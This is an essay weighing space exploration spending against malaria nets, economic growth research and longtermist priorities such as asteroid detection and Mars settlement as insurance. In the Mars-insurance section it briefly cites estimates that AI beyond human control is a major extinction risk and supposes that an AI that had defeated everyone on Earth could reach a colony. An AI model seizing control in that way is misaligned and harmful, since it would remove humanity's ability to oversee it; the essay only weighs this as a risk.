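Health programmes can be scored on the same scale. GiveWell values preventing a young child's death from malaria at 116 times the benefit of doubling someone's spending for a year. With logarithmic welfare, one doubling is worth about 34,700 of the dollars that score 1, so preventing the death is worth about $4 million. If preventing it costs $5,000, each dollar scores about 800. At $10,000, each dollar scores about 400, still three times the highest figure in the table. Research would score higher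 only if preventing a death cost more than about $30,000 and Davidson's generous assumption about spillovers held.

Someone who puts a much lower value on a child's life, or a much higher one on discovery, will get a different answer. The research scores are all for research in general, and none include the pleasure of knowing how the Moon formed. If saving a life costs $10,000, $1 billion of health spending does as much good as $400 billion spread among typical Americans, or nearly $1,200 each. To do as much good purely through knowledge, $1 billion spent at NASA would have to produce discoveries worth that much to each American, though people in other countries may enjoy them too.

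### The case for growth over nets

Some people who care about global poverty think nets are the wrong benchmark. In January 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued in *Growth and the case against randomista development* that donors should pay for research and advocacy on economic growth in poor countries. "Randomista" is a nickname for economists who favour programmes they can test in randomised trials, as researchers have tested nets and cash.

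Hillebrandt and Halstead's evidence is mostly historical. No country became rich through bed nets or cash grants. In a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states who had escaped poverty, three credited help from a charity and one had won the lottery. Average incomes also explain most of the differences in welfare between countries, including much of the difference in life expectancy. Hillebrandt and Halstead admit that growth isn't all that matters, and that public health has lengthened lives at every level of income.

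Their most striking figures come from the development economist Lant Pritchett. India's growth sped up in the early 1990s and again from 2002, which added about $3.6 trillion to its output. Before that, the Ford Foundation had helped to pay for a think tank in Delhi that promoted economic reform. Pritchett supposes that the foundation gave $36 million, and multiplies the chance that the money made the think tank possible by the chance that the think tank brought about the reforms:

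| | Money created the think tank | Think tank caused the reforms | Expected gain | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 10% | $180 billion | $5,000 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 1% | $3.6 billion | $100 |

A well-tested programme that gives very poor families training, savings plans and productive assets returns about $1.60 per dollar.

If the people who gain live on $1,000 a year, a growth grant has to return $16 per dollar to match nets. Pritchett's $36 million would do so if it had about one chance in 6,000 of causing the whole $3.6 trillion gain. Nobody can tell whether the true chance was one in 600, which would make the grant the better use of money, or one in 60,000, which would favor nets. Like Stuhlinger's microscope, the think tank was picked as an example after it had succeeded. *Economic policy in poor countries*, a reply on the forum where the essay appeared,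 calls the example "simply wrong".

The economist Chris Blattman objects that the case for growth "has to be made partly on faith", because it is hard to connect an economist's salary to somebody's better life 40 years later. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared a Nobel prize for their work on randomised trials, argue that economists know very little about how to make countries grow. Hillebrandt and Halstead answer that China, Vietnam and Indonesia changed policy partly on economists' advice and then grew fast. They concede that some Latin American and former Soviet countries also took economists' advice and did badly, but argue that such advice can still be worth giving, just as a drug can be worth prescribing even if it fails many patients.

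Open Philanthropy, a large health funder now called Coefficient Giving, has since tried the idea, though it was at first sceptical that an outside donor could do anything useful about growth. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença (2024), in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, announced that the funder would spend at least $30 million over three years. An early grant of $500,000 let Arvind Subramanian, once the Indian government's chief economic adviser, work full-time for the state of Tamil Nadu, which has 76 million people. The state adopted two of his team's proposals for its electricity market. If these proposals eventually add a dollar a year to the average income there, and the state would not have adopted them anyway, the grant will have done more good than the same money spent on nets.

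The argument gives little support for funding NASA. Growth in India helps poor people, whereas most of the measured gains from American research go to people who are not poor. If Hillebrandt and Halstead are right, the opportunity cost of a Mars programme is greater than the value of the bed nets the same money could have bought.

### Splitting a budget

Space may still deserve some funding even if health scores higher, because the scores measure the good done by the next dollar. The tenth-best health project, for example, may do less good than the best telescope. A funder can divide the budget by moving money to whichever programme would do more good with the next dollar, until the next dollar would do equal good in both.

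Suppose a government has $100 billion. The benefit of each programme rises with the logarithm of its budget, and health has nine times the weight:

total benefit = 9 × log(health) + 1 × log(space)

The next billion is then worth about 9 ÷ health in one programme and 1 ÷ space in the other.

| Health | Space | Next billion to health | Next billion to space |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 0.18 | 0.02 |
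| $90 billion | $10 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $95 billion | $5 billion | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The best split is 90 percent for health and 10 percent for space. At 95 to 5, the health budget already covers the good health projects, while some good space projects go unfunded.

Suppose returns are constant, so that every dollar spent on health does nine units of good and every dollar spent on space does one. Health should then get the whole budget. It should still get the whole budget if the ratio were 1.1 to 1, because moving a dollar from space to health would always increase the total good.

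The logarithm makes the first dollar for space almost infinitely valuable, so anyone who assumes it has guaranteed a space programme before looking at any evidence. Large projects don't have returns like this. A half-built Mars ship carries nobody, so the sensible choices for a crewed voyage may be to fund it fully or not at all. The cost of saving a life with nets also rises fairly slowly at first, from $5,000 to $8,000 in GiveWell's Nigerian illustration, which is closer to constant returns than the logarithm implies.

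If governments were already spending $60 billion on health and $40 billion on space, the next dollar would do six times as much good in health. Under the rule, a donor with $1 billion should then give all of it to health rather than copy the ideal split.

Coefficient Giving uses this rule to divide its money. It tries to make only grants that score at least about 2,000 on a scale like Davidson's, and it set its 2026 contribution to GiveWell so that the last grant on each side would be about equally good. To compare the two, it converted GiveWell's estimates into its own, multiplying them by 1.18 in 2022 and by 1.6 by 2025. The multiplier rose largely because the two organisations' ratings of a sample of Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them for research or policy, differed by a factor of about three, though they nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants.

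The two groups have similar aims and methods and have compared their work for years. If their estimates of the value of a vaccine research grant differ threefold, people are unlikely to agree about the value of a Mars voyage. One of the two people who explained the decision also favoured supporting safe, well-tested programmes alongside risky ones, even if the risky ones scored slightly higher. The other thought the estimates already accounted for that.

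### Weinberg's criteria

Governments divided science budgets long before anyone scored grants like this. In 1963 Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, proposed criteria for choosing between whole fields of science in an essay reprinted in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy, and the Scientist Administrator*. He thought scientists had avoided the choice because their budgets were growing so fast. The usual method was to ask a panel of experts in the field, but he wrote that on such a panel "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same".

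Weinberg asked two questions that such experts can answer. Is the field ready for rapid progress, and are its scientists any good? He considered these necessary but not enough, and added three that outsiders should help to judge:

1. Technological merit: does the work serve a practical aim that is itself worthwhile?
2. Scientific merit: how much does it help neighbouring sciences?
3. Social merit: does it serve human welfare and the values of society?

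He then marked five fields, including his own:

| Field | Weinberg's assessment |
|---|---|
| Molecular biology | A+ for scientific merit, very high social merit; give it all the support it can use |
| Nuclear energy | Very high technological and social merit |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people and important subjects, but no clear way to attack the main problems |
| High-energy physics | Excellent people, but remote from other sciences and from human needs |
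| Crewed space flight | Competent people, but remote from human affairs and the rest of science |

He wrote that if the point of a Moon landing was prestige, the government should ask whether it would gain more by restoring the waterlogged soils of Pakistan's Indus valley. He did rate space highly on one count, as the enterprise best suited to international cooperation. He also exempted cheap science from his outside tests, because society can support it much as it supports musicians.

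Victor Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European laboratory for high-energy physics, objected in June 1964 in an exchange printed as Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*. He accepted all three outside criteria, but he thought it superficial to call the study of the structure of protons and neutrons remote, because they make up all ordinary matter. He argued that relativity also had little bearing on most laboratory work, yet its insight into space and time would have justified spending even more than physicists were then getting. Weinberg replied that relativity had been cheap, and that for an expensive field he wanted to know whether other scientists were waiting for its results. He said that chemistry and much of physics could not advance in 1926 without a theory of the atom, whereas almost nobody outside cosmology was waiting for CERN's results.

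So the two physicists agreed on the criteria but still disagreed about the mark. Each was also judging a field on which his own laboratory depended, though Weinberg admitted his bias. Weinberg's forecasting record is mixed. Molecular biology has deserved the A+ he gave it. But he also expected that a tenth of the spending on crewed space flight would, within 10 or 15 years, produce reactors able to supply energy for millions of years, and such reactors still produce very little of the world's electricity.

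The criteria are more useful for sorting projects within a space programme. A satellite that tracks drought does well on technological and social merit. A robot that looks for life on Mars has little practical use, but finding any would give biologists their first example of life beyond the Earth, one of the largest contributions one science could make to another. It is harder to see what sending a crew to Mars would add for neighbouring sciences to justify the extra cost.

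In a sequel, Weinberg separated research with a practical goal from research for its own sake. He thought practical research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with physics. For example, someone with $200 million a year to slow India's population growth could study fertility or hand out existing contraceptives. By the same logic, malaria vaccine research competes with bed nets, and telescopes compete with particle accelerators. Weinberg left it to politicians to decide how much society should spend on science for its own sake compared with schools or foreign aid.

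### The worst off and the taxpayer

Every calculation in this section adds up benefits without giving anyone priority. In Davidson's model, raising 1,000 people's incomes by 0.01 percent is as good as raising one person's by 10 percent. Many philosophers think this gives too little weight to the worst off. Derek Parfit described the view, now called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to include this in the calculations is to make the value of an extra dollar fall faster as income rises than it does under the logarithm. If it falls with the square of income, a dollar is worth 2,500 times as much to someone on $1,000 as to someone on $50,000, instead of 50 times.

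T. M. Scanlon objected to adding up small benefits across many people. He imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain, while millions watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him means cutting off the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. A child dying of malaria has a stronger complaint than anyone who would miss a few photographs of Jupiter. One difficulty is that nobody can identify the child in advance. The Congo grant should prevent one death for every 690 additional nets, so each family receives only a small reduction in risk. But one of those children would have died, and it seems odd for that child's complaint to weaken because we don't know which child it is.

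These views strengthen the case against expensive space programmes, but they can also conflict with saving the most lives per dollar. The worst-off child may live in a war zone where a clinic costs far more to run, and a funder who looks only for the cheapest lives to save would not help that child. Helping the worst off and saving lives cheaply don't always conflict. A $3 million grant described by Coefficient Giving for treating malnourished children in Somalia should prevent more than 550 deaths, at about $5,500 each.

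The other objection is that NASA's budget comes from American taxpayers, and a government is not a charity. If voters want to see the moons of Saturn, their representatives may be entitled to pay for it, just as they pay for parks and monuments, which don't save lives either. Weinberg made a similar point against scientists when he wrote that to most of the public "good houses are more important than good science".

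A stricter version, which Robert Nozick defended, holds that the state has no right to tax people for other people's benefit. That would rule out foreign aid, but also the Mars programme, since many taxpayers don't want one. The democratic version is stronger. It protects Congress's right to decide, but it doesn't show that Congress has decided well. A man may have every right to spend his savings on a yacht, and his friends can still tell him what else he could have done with the money. Voters typically say that foreign aid should get a tenth of the federal budget. If Congress gave it that much, the increase alone would be more than 20 times NASA's budget.

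## Space settlement and the long-term future

If settling space allowed vastly more people to live, or saved humanity from extinction, the benefit would far outweigh that of saving children from malaria at about $5,000 each. A space programme that slightly improved humanity's chance of surviving could do more good than all the bed nets anyone will ever buy. This argument depends on large claims about the future rather than on spin-offs or economic returns, and people who accept those claims disagree about whether they support going to Mars.

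### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros) and supposed that each could support 10 billion people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people at a time

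If people live for a century, each century of delay in settling space means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means some 30 trillion fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 100 trillion. His estimate rises to 10³⁸ lives a century if conscious minds could run on computers built around the stars.

These lives are "lost" only in the sense that they never begin. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness considers that a real loss. Many people disagree, and Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, quotes John Broome's reason: if a person never exists, there is nobody for whom this is worse. Someone who accepts Broome's point can still care about the future, but won't consider it a tragedy if other galaxies stay empty.

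Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring settlement forward by decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny share of the possible future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion years. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher instead treats the numbers as a reason to launch as soon as possible.

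If a crash programme brought settlement forward by a century, it would add one ten-millionth to the total value of a billion-year future. Spending the same money on safety would do as much good if it raised humanity's chance of survival by one in 10 million. If the programme raised the risk of extinction by more than that, it would do harm on balance. So a utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's numbers has no reason to hurry to Mars unless a settlement there would make extinction less likely.

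### Mars as insurance

Elon Musk thinks it would. He describes an independent colony as a way to "back up the biosphere", according to Distillations. The principle is sound, because a disaster on Earth can't end humanity if enough people live elsewhere and can carry on alone. How much protection this gives depends on the disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of various existential catastrophes over the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice* (2020):

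| Risk | Ord's estimate | Would a self-sufficient Mars settlement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby exploding star | 1 in 1 billion | No more likely than Earth |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless it was a target |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, if ships stopped in time |
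| Artificial intelligence beyond human control | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

Ord's figures are judgements, and they include permanent collapse as well as extinction. If they are even roughly right, the disasters that Mars protects against most reliably are fairly unlikely. A reply to *Could humanity be saved by sending people to other planets?* points out that an AI that had defeated everyone on Earth could presumably reach a small colony too. Mars would offer better protection against a pandemic because the journey takes months, so most infections would become apparent on the way, though a group that wanted to kill everyone could send the germ deliberately.

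Surviving on Mars is also harder than surviving most disasters on Earth. According to an essay in The Space Review, it is "not very" likely that a catastrophe would leave all of Earth less habitable than Antarctica. After a nuclear war, Earth would still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity. Anyone with the equipment to live on Mars could use it more easily on Earth.

The settlement would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. The settlers would also have to make medicines, computer chips and spare parts for their air systems. The best-known test of a sealed habitat, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, began in 1991 with eight people. Within about 16 months the oxygen had fallen from 21 percent to around 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. Morgan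 and Lee Irons argue, in a study reported by Universe Today, that settlements without Earth-like natural systems would collapse before long. They may be too pessimistic, but a colony that depends on deliveries would die soon after Earth stopped sending them. Mars would therefore offer little insurance during the century that Ord's estimates cover.

Nobody knows what such a colony would cost. Musk has spoken of sending about a million tonnes of cargo. Gottlieb writes that NASA's space shuttle cost $54,500 for each kilogram it carried into orbit, and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cut this to roughly $2,700. At that price, launching a million tonnes would cost $2.7 trillion. At the $10 a kilogram that SpaceX is targeting for its newer rocket, Starship, it would cost $10 billion. Both totals cover only the launch to low Earth orbit, not the cargo itself.

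Shelters on Earth have no agreed price either, but comparable buildings exist. The current American station at the South Pole, which opened in 2008, cost about $170 million and houses around 150 people in summer. Ten such stations would cost $1.7 billion, or 7 percent of NASA's annual budget. Five years of dried food for 1,500 people, at $3,000 per person per year, would add about $22 million. Protection against a pandemic would cost more, because some residents would have to stay isolated at all times. The total would still be small compared with the cost of a city on Mars, and the shelters could be ready within a decade or two.

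A distant colony might survive disasters that shelters on Earth would not, because the shelters all share one planet, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković emphasises in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). Mars may also attract funding from people who would never pay for a bunker. Gottlieb follows Ord in saying that settlement is inspiring enough to bring in new money, which is plausible for Musk's own fortune but less so for NASA's budget.

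Mason is right that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but this is not urgent because it will take hundreds of millions of years. A Boston Review article about a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney compares leaving now to packing straight away because you will have to move out of your parents' house one day.

### The search for asteroids

Some space projects reduce the risk of extinction without moving anyone off Earth. The search for dangerous asteroids is the most measurable example in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which defends the view that the effects of today's actions on the far future matter most.

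NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in the 1990s. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and found more than 90 percent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. It had also searched over 99 percent of the sky for asteroids at least 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. None of the asteroids it found was on course to hit the Earth, so the survey saved no lives. It was valuable because, before anyone looked, there was a chance that it would give warning of an impact in time.

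Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, supplies the assumptions. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Such an impact would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and a warning would remove 5 percent of that danger, because people might deflect the asteroid or stock shelters:

1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 3 billion

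So spending $71 million reduced the chance of human extinction by 1 in 3 billion. To convert this into lives, Greaves and MacAskill multiply it by the number of people who would never live if humanity went extinct. Their most cautious estimate of that number is 10¹⁴, which assumes that 10 billion people a century live on Earth for a million years. The next, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System. Their main estimate is 10²⁴.

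They make the same calculation for three other ways to reduce existential risk, and compare all four with bed nets, which they thought saved a life for $4,000. For the nets they count only people helped in the near future:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
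| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If humanity never leaves the Earth, the original asteroid survey saved a life for every $2,000, about twice as many lives per dollar as bed nets. On the same assumption, completing the survey would cost $3.6 million per life saved, because it has already removed most of the risk, which according to Big Think fell from 1 in 200 million a year to less than 1 in 15 billion. Further spending on the search for large asteroids would save more lives per dollar than bed nets only if people have some chance of settling space. The calculation doesn't require them to do so soon, so a longtermist can value the search because it protects future settlers and still oppose a crash programme to settle space.

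Preparing for pandemics does more than 600 times as much good as finding the remaining asteroids. This ratio doesn't depend on how many future people there are, because both estimates are multiplied by that number. A funder who accepts the table's estimates should therefore put money into preparing for pandemics before finding asteroids. The table's figure for AI is the highest, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports it.

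The asteroid figures are less reliable than they look. Newberry uses a cost of $600 million, which includes later spending, and so gets $18,000 a life for past work instead of $2,000. For finding the remaining asteroids, he gives just under $1,800 a life, while Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions give $3.6 million. His figure is about 2,000 times lower because that calculation treats every large impact as an extinction, which multiplies the benefit by 100, and every warning as a complete success, which multiplies it by another 20. The second assumption replaces a 5 percent figure that he calls a "place-holder".

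We can also ignore future generations and count only the people an impact would kill. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people. The chance of one hitting in a century was about 1 in 5,000 before the survey. With the same 5 percent benefit from a warning, the search saved 19,000 lives on average:

1.9 billion × 1/5,000 × 1/20 = 19,000

At $600 million, the search costs about $31,600 per life saved, as Newberry calculates. At $71 million it would cost $3,700, close to the figure for nets. More searching would save fewer people, since the remaining chance of such an impact is about 1 in 120,000. If it costs $1.2 billion and a warning still helps only one time in 20, each life saved costs $1.5 million. American agencies typically value a life at around $9 million when they set safety rules, so more searching would be worth the money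 by that standard, but a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy nets.

*Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022) reaches a much more favourable result for lobbying governments to spend more on asteroid defence. Tan expected lobbying to do badly but found it about twice as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. Part of the difference may be that a lobbyist who spends $1 hopes to move many dollars of government money, which could still have been used for something else.

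### Whether settlers would bring war

Every estimate above assumes that more people would be good. Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space would more likely produce war and suffering on an enormous scale. Torres summarized the argument for general readers in "Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space" (*Nautilus*, 2018).

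People on different worlds would slowly evolve apart, and would change their bodies and minds much faster with technology. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge. Eventually the inhabitants of one world might not understand those of another, or even believe that they could feel pain. Each side would arm itself in case the other attacked, and would see the other's weapons as a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war between sides that both want peace.

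Within a country, a government prevents most attacks by punishing whoever attacks first. Thomas Hobbes called such a power the Leviathan. Torres thinks no Leviathan could work between stars. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a ship sent to stop a fight there would take about 80 years to arrive at a quarter of the speed of light. Threats of retaliation would also fail, because with so many armed worlds a victim might not know who had fired. In the *Futures* article, as quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres calls "every second of delayed colonization" immensely desirable, whereas a reader might conclude the opposite from Bostrom's numbers.

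Distance could just as easily prevent war. Danaher asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing when he doesn't need their land and they can't easily reach his. Ćirković adds that invaders would arrive tired and badly supplied to face defenders who had had decades to prepare, when they could get the same resources from billions of undefended stars. He also dismisses Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy galaxies, because he calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

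Ćirković is less convincing about human nature. He argues that aggression came from natural selection, so descendants who no longer reproduce biologically should lose it. Nobody has observed such beings, so his claim that they would be more peaceful is as much a guess as Torres's claim that they would not. Ćirković also accepts that they might fight over goals or ideologies, but says that Torres must show that these causes would matter.

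Gottlieb's best point for decisions about Mars is that Torres treats all space settlement alike. He cites a study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires which suggests that a government can function when messages take up to three months each way. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Torres's argument about distance is therefore a reason for caution about settling other star systems, which is probably centuries away.

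### Deudney's asteroid bombs

Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that settling even the Solar System would make human extinction more likely. Settlers would need to move asteroids to mine them, and anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. The publisher's description says such "planetoid bombs" could be millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons together. The Earth would be hard to defend because its strong gravity makes it expensive to send things up and easy to drop them down. Settlements would already have to control their people strictly, and constant danger would give rulers an excuse for despotism.

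This argument depends on political guesses that settlements would become independent, turn hostile and stay hostile. A critic in The Space Review complains that Deudney applies ideas from geopolitics on Earth without adapting them to the changing distances between planets. Unlike France and Germany, which always share a border, Earth and Mars can be anywhere from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometres apart.

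The use of asteroids as weapons is speculative too. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft became the first to measurably change an asteroid's orbit, by crashing into one about 160 metres across. A 10-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have nearly 250,000 times the mass, and nobody can yet steer one that size toward Earth or away from it.

Gottlieb answers that settlements would also help defend the Earth, since a deflecting spacecraft could start from many places and arrive sooner. He wants to compare the extra danger of deliberate strikes with the reduced danger of natural ones. That is the right comparison, but it seems to favour Deudney. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth naturally is now about 1 in 150 million a century. If hostile settlers had even a 1 in a million chance a century of directing one at the Earth, they would add far more risk than perfect defences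 could remove.

Looking for asteroids doesn't create this problem to the same degree, because a telescope can't change an asteroid's course. According to Boston Review, Deudney would slow expansion into space, strengthen the Outer Space Treaty, and put Mars settlement aside for now. Bowen, another reviewer, notes that Deudney does not object to robotic science or to uses of space that serve the Earth.

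### Whether the settlers' lives would be good

Even peaceful settlements could contain a great deal of suffering. Gottlieb suggests judging this with two ratios: how much happiness you think it takes to make up for each unit of suffering, and how much happiness the future will contain for each unit of suffering.

You can find your own answer to the moral question by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. How many happy people would there have to be before you would create it? Someone who says 1,000 wants ten happy people for every one who suffers. This person should favour settling space if it would lead to 50 happy people for every one who suffers, and oppose it if it would lead to only five. Someone who gives suffering the priority that Pearce does would say that no number is enough.

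Nobody can measure the other ratio in advance. Gottlieb is mildly optimistic because much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. Factory farms, for example, exist because people want meat. Raising cattle on Mars would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown without animals. But they might also bring animals to planets they had made habitable, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists the spread of wild animals as one way settlement could multiply suffering.

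Gottlieb also considers a case in which 2 billion people live on Venus with chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to change its climate. He thinks that on most reasonable moral theories, this would be better than an empty Venus, as long as the people's lives were worth living. Many people would disagree, including anyone who accepts Broome's argument. Gottlieb tentatively concludes that humanity should settle space, but he has little confidence in the assumptions behind that conclusion.

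His uncertainty matters because nearly all the expected good or bad in humanity's future comes from scenarios in which people settle space, according to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018). If those scenarios are bad on balance, the enormous numbers in Bostrom's argument are reasons not to settle space.

### Tiny chances of enormous futures

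A parent whose child is dying of malaria might reasonably object to the whole method. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a million people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Philosophers use the term "fanatical" for a theory that always recommends such gambles, and Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

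They cite a reply by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Most people would give up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million. If the chance keeps falling very slightly while the number saved grows much larger, each step looks like an improvement, yet enough steps lead to the one-in-a-trillion gamble. To avoid it, we must either at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance of saving more people, however many more, or give up the rule that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Both options are uncomfortable, but so is letting the 1,000 die for the gamble, and the sequence doesn't prove which we should accept.

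Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances are not that small. People sensibly wear bicycle helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. This reply doesn't apply to asteroid detection, the project with the best data. On their own assumptions, spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids has about a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. AI safety is more promising, but its odds are close to a guess.

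The size of the future is also uncertain. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 50 billion lives, one two-thousandth of the most cautious estimate in the table. Longtermists expect the danger to fall once people learn to control new technologies, and some hope that spreading through space will help. They may be right, but such large estimates of future lives depend on the danger falling.

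Well-intentioned plans for the long term can also go wrong. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future and concluded that the best way was to spread Christianity by force. They answer that people can only act on the evidence they have, and that research into better ways to help the future is itself a good use of resources. This is a fair defence of the planner's rationality, but it does not lessen the harm to the victims.

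T. M. Scanlon's example of the trapped technician supports the parent more directly. Reducing the risk of extinction gives each future person only a tiny benefit, while a bed net may save a particular child. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people also have a duty to vote or to cut their carbon emissions, even though doing so barely helps any one person. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves leaving identified people to die.

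Even a convinced longtermist need not want to divert all funding from fighting malaria. The longtermist argument concerns how to use additional resources when the world spends little on preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure it would still hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best such projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the modest claim that the standard arguments establish from the view that society should devote very large resources to the far future, and leave open which is more plausible.

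### Space projects that help now and later

Among space projects, satellites that observe the Earth do best at both reducing suffering now and protecting the long-term future. They already provide warnings of storms and failing harvests. If a huge eruption or a nuclear war darkened the sky, they would show where crops could still grow. Governments have also used satellites since the 1970s to check that other countries are keeping arms-control treaties, which is close to what Deudney wants from a space programme.

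The search for dangerous asteroids also helps protect people now and in the far future, though malaria nets save more lives now and preparing for pandemics probably does more for the far future. The search is therefore a good use of a space budget but not an obvious reason to enlarge one. Astronomers have found nearly all the big asteroids, so smaller ones now deserve most of the attention, since one 140 metres across could still destroy a city.

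Research on recycling air, water and food in a sealed habitat is a weaker reason to fund space exploration. It would make both spacecraft and shelters on Earth more reliable, and engineers can do most of it on the ground.

A crewed landing on Mars adds little on either count. A permanent settlement might one day be worth having as insurance, if it could support itself and the settlers stayed on good terms with Earth. But as Gottlieb points out, the insurance argument doesn't imply that people must start now. Someone who wants humanity to settle space can consistently spend this decade's money on preventing pandemics.
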